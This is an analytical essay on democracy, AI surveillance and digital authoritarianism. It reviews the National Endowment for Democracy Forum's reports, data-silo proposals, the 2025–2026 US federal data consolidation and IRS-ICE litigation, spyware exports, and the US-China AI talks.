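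Wright's democratic version has two requirements. First, a state needs some control over where others store and analyse its people's data. The United States held about 92 per cent of the Western world's data, and Wright pointed out that democracies would never accept China or Russia holding such a share. A government might, for instance, let others analyse sensitive personal data abroad only in countries that met certain standards. Second, the state must protect people from itself, through data protection law and limits on surveillance. People should be able to see their data in an understandable form and delete it easily, and nobody should share it by default.

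Governments will find the first requirement much more attractive than the second, because keeping data at home gives them more power and the second requirement restricts them. Wright's examples of wavering democracies included Hungary and Kenya, and courts and legislatures in such countries may be too weak to insist on the second requirement. A government could pass a law to keep data at home, call it democratic sovereignty, and never enact the second requirement. Wright noticed that his proposal might seem to vindicate China and Russia, but he had no mechanism for making states accept both requirements.

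Wright took the rights themselves from existing human rights law, as Donahoe and Metzger had proposed in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" (*Journal of Democracy*, 2019). Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, and Megan MacDuffee Metzger, a Stanford researcher, thought that AI needed no new ethical principles. Codes written by companies such as Google have little influence on anyone who did not help draft them, whereas most governments already accept the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, at least in words. They matched the declaration's articles to particular problems. For example, the right to equal protection covers biased data, and the rights to due process and an effective remedy cover decisions by software that nobody can explain. They also recommended "human rights by design", which means assessing a product's effects on people's rights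 during development. Wright applied this idea to technical standards.

Human rights law sets the same standard for every government, and Donahoe and Metzger applied it to democracies too, objecting to opaque AI systems that some American jurisdictions were using in sentencing and parole decisions. The standard is hard to enforce. Donahoe and Metzger acknowledged that states interpret and apply the law in "vastly different ways", and they called for consequences for violators without explaining who would impose them.

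Wright's third topic was foreign influence campaigns, including those during the pandemic. He blamed a market failure for much of the problem. Companies had put huge effort into building tools for advertisers, who spent about $84 billion on social media in 2019, but nobody had a similar incentive to protect users from manipulation. He wanted civil society groups and engineers to build such protections together. His example was Choice Shield, an app that would let people decide how many manipulated images they saw and who rated them. Wright was working on the app himself, which he disclosed only in an endnote.

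### Technical standards and the street light

The last part of the report covers technical standards, the agreed specifications that let different products work together. Wright considered them at least as important as international statements of principle, because they can determine a device's capabilities before any national law applies to it. Countries without the resources to write their own standards often adopt international ones.

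The report's clearest example of an affordance is an international standard for "smart street light" services, which was proposed by two Chinese companies, ZTE and China Mobile, and approved in June 2019. The standard includes an option to add video monitoring, and its requirements reportedly follow the design of ZTE's own Smart Street 2.0 light, which gives ZTE an advantage over its competitors. Adopting the standard is voluntary, and so is installing cameras. But a town that buys these lights has a network ready for cameras, and can add them later with a small purchase that residents may never hear about.

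Wright warned against exaggerating China's influence. He cited figures from a 2019 brief by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs on the secretariats of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A secretariat runs a committee's work and helps to set its agenda. China held less than 10 per cent of the secretariats in 2018, and the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan held almost all the rest.

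China has since gained more ISO secretariats. It held 68 in 2021, about 9 per cent of the total, according to *Participation in ISO* by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China. In *China's rise as a standards power*, the Dutch think tank Clingendael counted 90 in March 2025.

| Country | ISO secretariats, 2021 (SESEC) | ISO secretariats, March 2025 (Clingendael) |
|---|---|---|
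| Germany | 132 | 134 |
| United States | 98 | 92 |
| China | 68 | 90 |
| Japan | 81 | 84 |
| France | 79 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 77 | 76 |

China has therefore moved from sixth place to third, just behind the United States. If the total number of secretariats has stayed about the same, its share is now around 12 per cent. That is a substantial gain in four years, though part of it is a recovery, since China already held 79 in 2019.

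Besides holding secretariats, China can gain influence by submitting technical proposals and signing agreements on standards. In 2019, Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, more than the next three countries combined. By September 2019, China had also signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. Some of this effort may be less effective than it looks, since practitioners complained to Clingendael's researchers that quantity did not always mean quality.

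Wright also advised democracies not to push back so hard that the international bodies split, and mentioned a rumour that China was considering an Asian rival to them. The advice still looks good. Clingendael's researchers concluded that China was trying to reshape the existing system gradually from within. If the bodies split, democracies would lose the committees in which they still hold most of the leading positions.

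### Silos after language models

Wright described the AI of 2020 as good at perception and narrow, well-defined decisions. It was bad at judging context, and it needed huge amounts of data that people had laboriously labelled. For these reasons, he expected surveillance to dominate the next five to ten years of AI development.

Language models have made this description of AI outdated. They learn mostly from unlabelled text and can read a long case file, work out what matters in it and write a report.

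This weakens one of Wright's arguments for silos. He claimed that the only way to deny a surveillance state what it needs was to keep integrated data away from its AI systems, so that they had nothing good to train on. But a government can now apply a general model trained by someone else to its own files, without first collecting millions of labelled examples.

The rest of Wright's case has become stronger. A model cannot look up someone's tax return unless an official gives it access, however capable it is. In 2020, an official with several agencies' files still needed people to make sense of them, because names did not match and important facts were buried in written notes. Wright noted that AI-based social control required "extensive human involvement". A language model can now do much of that reading, so the same access gives the official more power. The National Endowment for Democracy's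 *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024), a later Forum report, likewise attributes an advantage to governments and companies with privileged access to large datasets.

Silos are therefore still worth having, mainly because they limit who can look people up. They do less to prevent inference. A model may be able to use purchase and location data that companies sell to guess that someone is ill, without access to their medical records.

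### Merging federal data in the United States

On 20 March 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to do roughly the opposite of what Wright had recommended. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", required agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, to authorize sharing and consolidation between agencies, and to withdraw or change any guidance that stood in the way within 30 days. Trump also demanded "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. These requirements applied only as far as the law allowed.

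There is a good case for merging some data. An agency without access to death records may keep paying people who have died, and a state without access to its neighbour's unemployment claims will not notice someone claiming in both. Keeping data separate can also hide waste from the people whose job is to find it. Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025), an opinion article in favour of the order, calls data silos an obstacle to transparency and accountability.

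Wright agreed that some sharing makes government more efficient, but his case-by-case rule would miss much of this fraud because investigators often don't know which cases to ask about until they have compared the records in bulk. A better rule might let agencies compare records in bulk for one stated purpose and forbid them to use the results for anything else. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, reportedly wanted a single central database, which would break that rule. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* similarly argues that government data sharing should depend on a specific purpose.

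Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, described what followed as three waves: access by DOGE, then data sharing with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and then attempts to purge state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo, who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, consider the consolidation unlawful, but judges have been more divided.

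The best-documented case is an agreement between ICE and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agreement relied on an existing section of the tax code, so it did not result solely from Trump's order. That section works much like one of Wright's silos. An official who wants a taxpayer's information for a criminal case must supply the person's name and address, and the IRS may give the information only to people "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

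ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses and sent all its answers to a single ICE employee. In about 90 per cent of the disclosures, it had matched a name and a taxpayer number without checking the address ICE supplied, and some of the supplied addresses read "Unknown Address".

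In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement. The judges held that the law probably permits the IRS to disclose addresses in response to proper requests, and they declined to read a ban on mass requests into it. In September the same court upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had used. The judges found that the IRS had failed to require addresses or to restrict who received the information. They also criticized the automated review of millions of records without individual checks, as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports.

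Wright's general worry was justified, since the IRS collected these addresses to administer taxes and another agency used them for something else. But the February ruling exposes a gap in his solution, because requiring officials to ask case by case does not limit the number of cases. Software can make a million requests almost as easily as one. The matching required only names and numbers, not advanced AI. No foreign government had to exploit the weakness, although Wright had presented authoritarian competitors as the main threat.

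Merging data can also produce mistakes, as happened with SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship. It originally covered only people born abroad, but the administration expanded it to include citizens born in the United States. By September 2025 states had used it to check more than 33 million voters, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit tries to block the Trump administration's efforts* (2025). In Texas, an investigation republished by Raw Story found that the state had wrongly flagged at least 87 voters as noncitizens. That is a small number compared with the millions of records involved, but state officials had told counties to demand proof of citizenship from everyone flagged and to remove those who did not reply, so a citizen who missed a letter could lose the right to vote. In March 2026 the White House went further and ordered agencies to compile lists of confirmed citizens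 in every state. The privacy group EPIC noted that the data for these lists is held by separate agencies for security and privacy reasons.

Courts can block future disclosures more easily than they can undo past ones. In February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received, and the government appealed. In New York, another judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' data with the Department of Homeland Security because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that the recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

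## What followed from 2021, and challenges to the democracy-versus-autocracy framing

### Kalathil in government

In January 2021 Kalathil joined the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. She set up a new directorate for democracy and human rights there and oversaw the first US strategy against corruption, according to her profile at the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy. She also oversaw the organization of the first Summit for Democracy. Axios reported in *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) that her team was one of several working on China.

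President Biden held the Summit for Democracy on 9 and 10 December 2021, and leaders from 100 governments made pledges on resisting authoritarianism, fighting corruption and protecting human rights. Biden promised up to $424 million over the following year, if Congress agreed, for five areas of work, including technology. Samantha Power, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), announced the main technology measures, according to the White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021). They included a shared fund for tools that get around censorship, a plan to work out rules with Canada and Denmark on the use of surveillance technology, and prizes for "democracy-affirming technologies", products with democratic values built into their design.

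Another measure was the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States launched with Australia, Denmark and Norway. Governments already require licences for many exports with military uses. The four countries wanted licensing officials to consider human rights too, so that a company could not freely sell spyware to a government that would use it on journalists. But in the *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), they promised only a "voluntary, nonbinding" code of conduct. A larger group of states issued the code in March 2023 (Thompson Hine, *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issues Voluntary Code of Conduct*), more than a year after Kalathil had left the White House.

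Kalathil's documented role was organizing the Summit. In its accounts, the White House names Power and Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, as announcing the technology measures, but does not say who designed them. Several of the measures resemble the Forum's ideas. The United States wanted more governments to join the multistakeholder bodies that Kalathil had defended in 2017, and the prizes would have suited Wright, who wanted engineers to build protections for citizens. Eileen Donahoe, whose work on human rights law Wright had used, spoke on the Summit's panel on digital authoritarianism.

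However, these ideas were common among people who worked on technology and rights. Before the Summit met, Givens (2021) asked in *At Democracy Summit, Governments Must Commit to a Tech Policy Agenda* for action on data privacy and government surveillance. Export controls also differ from the 2020 proposal by Kalathil, Walker and Ludwig, who wanted civil society to examine how governments use the surveillance systems they import. An export licence instead restricts the company that sells those systems.

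The guest list showed how hard it is to sort countries into democracies and autocracies. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, counted three invited countries that Freedom House rated "Not Free": Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Some of the work continued after Kalathil left. By March 2023 USAID was running digital democracy programmes in Serbia and Zambia and preparing six more, according to the White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023). A year later 17 governments had joined a statement against the misuse of commercial spyware, according to an official in the White House's *Background Press Call on U.S. Efforts to Counter Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2024). The foreign aid was easier to undo than the diplomacy, as the Trump administration showed when it closed USAID in 2025.

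Kalathil returned to the subject in February 2024 at the German Marshall Fund, a policy organization in Washington, whose Alliance for Securing Democracy started two projects with $1 million from the Rockefeller Foundation. Kalathil led one, which brought together officials and civil society groups from different democracies to compare ways of resisting foreign interference. It built on her 2018 proposal to Congress that institutions facing pressure from Beijing should share what they know and take common positions. Her colleague Lindsay Gorman led the other project, on AI, which encouraged newsrooms to adopt technology for showing where an image or video came from, beginning with Mexico's election that June.

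### The Forum after Kalathil

The Forum meanwhile paid more attention to what democracies themselves did with AI. Beth Kerley, who worked on technology there, wrote or edited much of its work on the subject. Her 2023 report, *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, discussed how civil society could influence the rules for AI, including those for democratic governments, whose agencies were buying AI systems the public knew little about.

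In October 2024 Kerley, Carl Miller and Fernanda Campagnucci followed it with a report on how people could use AI to strengthen democracy. One of its chapters, the National Endowment for Democracy's *AI for Civil Society* (2024), describes competing ideas of what democratic AI might mean. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw it in geopolitical terms and thought a "coalition of like-minded countries" should keep the lead in AI and shape the rules for everyone. Others wanted to use AI to improve public deliberation.

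Taiwan has tried something close to the second idea. Its digital minister, Audrey Tang, spoke at the 2021 Summit about using digital polls to build public trust. In Polis, software that Taiwan has used for such consultations, people vote on one another's short statements. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that opposing groups both accept. Officials can use the results to see where a compromise might lie, but they don't have to act on them.

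A coalition of democracies could satisfy Altman's idea but not the deliberative one if it won the race to build the best AI and then used it to watch its own citizens. The Forum's chapter starts from the view that nobody can assume AI will develop in ways that help democracy, and this applies as much to Washington as to Beijing. This position is more demanding than that of the 2017 report on sharp power, whose researchers inventoried only Chinese and Russian activity.

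The Forum continued to work on its older concerns. In June 2024 it published the National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit*, on generative AI and information manipulation. That September, it held a workshop on how authoritarian states were changing global technology rules. Two UN agreements from that year, the Global Digital Compact and the Convention against Cybercrime, could "reshape the digital playing field", according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Forum Focus* (2025).

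The cybercrime convention illustrates what Kalathil and her colleagues feared in 2020, when they wrote about Russia using treaties to promote its own idea of cybersecurity. Russia had started the negotiations, and human rights groups warned that governments could use the treaty's powers to collect and share evidence against critics as well as criminals. The General Assembly still adopted it without a vote. Democracies had negotiated some safeguards and then let the treaty through, so the outcome was not simply a victory for either camp.

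On 11 February 2025 the Forum published *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, by Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations. Weber looked at Chinese work on AI surveillance, brain and immersive technologies, quantum technology and digital currency, all of which could let a state collect or read data that it previously could not. A central bank's digital currency, for example, can give officials a record of purchases that cash would have hidden. Weber wrote mostly about what these technologies might make possible, and several were years from wide use.

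The Forum then published almost nothing for 17 months. Its publications page on the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) website lists no reports between Weber's and one dated 15 July 2026. The Forum does not explain the gap there, but the most likely cause is the loss of money. In early 2025 the Trump administration began withholding funds that Congress had approved for NED. NED suspended grants, put staff on leave and sued in March. In August a federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, ordered the government to stop withholding the funds, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an amendment that would have ended NED's funding.

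Walker had restated the older argument to a congressional commission in February 2025, nine days after Weber's report appeared. His *China as the Keystone of a Global Network of Autocracies* (2025) described closer cooperation among repressive governments, with China at the centre. *Testing the Limits*, the Forum's July 2026 report by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, similarly argued that China and Russia now face fewer constraints and have better tools. Iran, for instance, had used Chinese and Russian technology to suppress mass protests. One chapter covers Chinese and Russian support for Angola's authoritarian government, which Biden had invited to the Summit five years earlier.

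Kevin Sheives, the Forum's director, also blamed democracies for part of the problem. He wrote that the United States and some European countries had "dramatically" cut their funding for democracy abroad, threatening both activists' budgets and the moral support they relied on. The Forum had direct experience of this, because the US government had tried to cut off funding to its parent organization.

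The Forum was publishing again by the summer of 2026, and in September it announced a collection of essays on fundamental freedoms. But its first report after the gap was again about China and Russia, and the Forum's list had no similar follow-up to Kerley's work on AI within democracies by then.

### Democracies also build, buy and sell surveillance

*Testing the Limits* lists current methods for repressing people abroad, and under surveillance exports it names only Russia and China. Some of the best-known cases of such exports involve companies from democracies. In 2018 researchers at the Citizen Lab found that an operator they linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Abdulaziz had been in close contact with Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed that October.

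The US government knew about this trade. A month before the Summit, it restricted American exports to two Israeli companies, NSO and Candiru, because they had supplied spyware that governments used against journalists and activists, according to the White House's *Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative Launched at the Summit for Democracy* (2021). Yet the four countries' joint statement mentioned only misuse by "authoritarian governments". A US Senate subcommittee later heard that companies in India, Israel and Italy had been marketing spyware to oppressive governments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Threats to Cyberspace from Authoritarianism and Global Competition*.

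In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by Carnegie in 2019, Feldstein tried to count the countries using surveillance technologies more common than spyware. He searched news reports, company websites and other public sources on 176 countries for signs of three technologies: smart city platforms, facial recognition and "smart policing" (software that analyses data to direct police work). He found at least one of them in 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of those countries and American companies supplied 32.

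Feldstein then sorted the countries by type of government:

| Type of government | Share using AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral or illiberal democracies | 41% |
| Electoral or competitive autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

These numbers fit poorly with the idea that autocracies use AI surveillance and democracies resist it, but they do not show that democracies do more of it. A country with cameras in one city counts the same as a country with cameras everywhere, and Feldstein did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones. Advanced democracies are also richer, and their newspapers are freer to report what the police have bought. Feldstein thought the quality of a country's governance mattered most in whether it would use the technology for repression.

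In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman assembled data on 1,636 AI export deals. China led in facial recognition with 201 deals, and the United States came second with 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technology from China.

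This is the best evidence for the Forum's position. It suggests that something about Chinese surveillance AI, or the way Chinese companies sell it, appeals to governments worried about protest. The study also found that such imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions. This finding is harder to interpret, because a government that plans to crack down might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, so the cameras may not have caused the decline. The United States was also active in this market.

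The political scientist Seva Gunitsky compared democracies and autocracies on public debate rather than surveillance. "The Great Online Convergence" (*War on the Rocks*, 2020), his essay that Kalathil has cited, argued that the two were becoming more alike online. Autocrats had once feared social media as a means of organizing protest, but they learned to use it to spread their own messages and confuse their opponents. Politicians in democracies adopted similar methods, so the powerful in both systems were using platforms to manipulate the public.

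If Gunitsky is right, a definition of digital influence that covers only authoritarian regimes will miss a growing share of the problem. The Forum's own research partly supports him. Jackson's examples from 2018 included one that originated in a democracy, the South Korean intelligence service's secret online campaign for a presidential candidate.

### Whether courts, elections and a free press make the difference

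The best reply to Gunitsky is what happened next in South Korea, where prosecutors charged the head of the intelligence service, Won Sei-hoon, and the courts sent him to prison. Defenders of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing can accept that both kinds of government use the same tools and still say that the tools are less dangerous where judges can punish officials, reporters can expose them and voters can remove them. Kalathil, Walker and Ludwig made a version of this case in 2020, when they named public argument as the main advantage of open societies.

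Poland shows both the strength of the reply and its limits. Under the Law and Justice party, Polish agencies used Pegasus against targets including Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's campaign in the 2019 election. The party lost power in 2023. The new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, then disclosed that the agencies had used the spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, and in March 2024 Poland joined the international statement against spyware misuse. This kind of correction is hard to imagine in China. But the full number came out only after an election, and spying on the opposition's campaign manager makes it harder for the opposition to win one.

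The reply therefore holds in the long run in countries where elections still work. It is less reassuring for weak democracies, where Chinese surveillance AI sells well, and it barely addresses harm done before anyone finds out. The court cases over merging federal data in the United States showed the same weakness.

Another question is whether AI itself helps autocracies more than democracies. Sheives thought that cameras, spyware and AI now do work that once took huge numbers of security officers and informants. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Kao, provides some evidence for this. It found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

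In the October 2026 *Journal of Democracy*, Jie (Jason) Lian countered that "seeing is not enforcing": a camera can identify a protester, but police officers still have to make the arrest, and they can shirk or disobey. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) likewise rejected the idea that AI simply favours autocracies. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, they argued that it brings pressures and opportunities to every kind of government.

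Lian's point also applies to democracies. Police officers, civil servants and engineers protect people's freedom under any political system when they refuse improper orders, and using AI to do their work removes a chance to refuse. An engineer's employer can also refuse, which is roughly what happened in the United States in 2026.

### Two tests from 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld another, 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence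 its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The September decision still stood in mid-November.

The dispute partly resembles the Communist Party's hold over Chinese internet companies, which Kalathil described to Congress in 2018, because a government used its power over a company that had tried to limit surveillance. Unlike those companies, Anthropic could argue in public, sue, and win one of its two cases, which supports the framing's defenders. But the judges were deciding whether the government could penalize Anthropic, and a company's contract is a poor place to settle how far a state may watch its citizens. Only a law would bind every supplier and agency, since a competitor could agree to the terms that Anthropic refused.

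The other test is how the two camps deal with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

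The United States and China both have reason to hold such talks, because a dangerous accident with AI could hurt people in both countries, and neither government needs to share the other's values to want a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. A strict version of the framing would make such talks look naive, since it treats China mainly as a source of harmful norms.

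The talks carry a risk that the Forum's writers would recognize, because "human control" is ambiguous. It can mean that engineers can shut down a malfunctioning system, or that officials decide what an AI may tell the public. Russia had exploited a similar ambiguity in the word "cybersecurity". American negotiators could reduce the risk by limiting any agreement to specific matters, such as when to report an incident and what to disclose about it.
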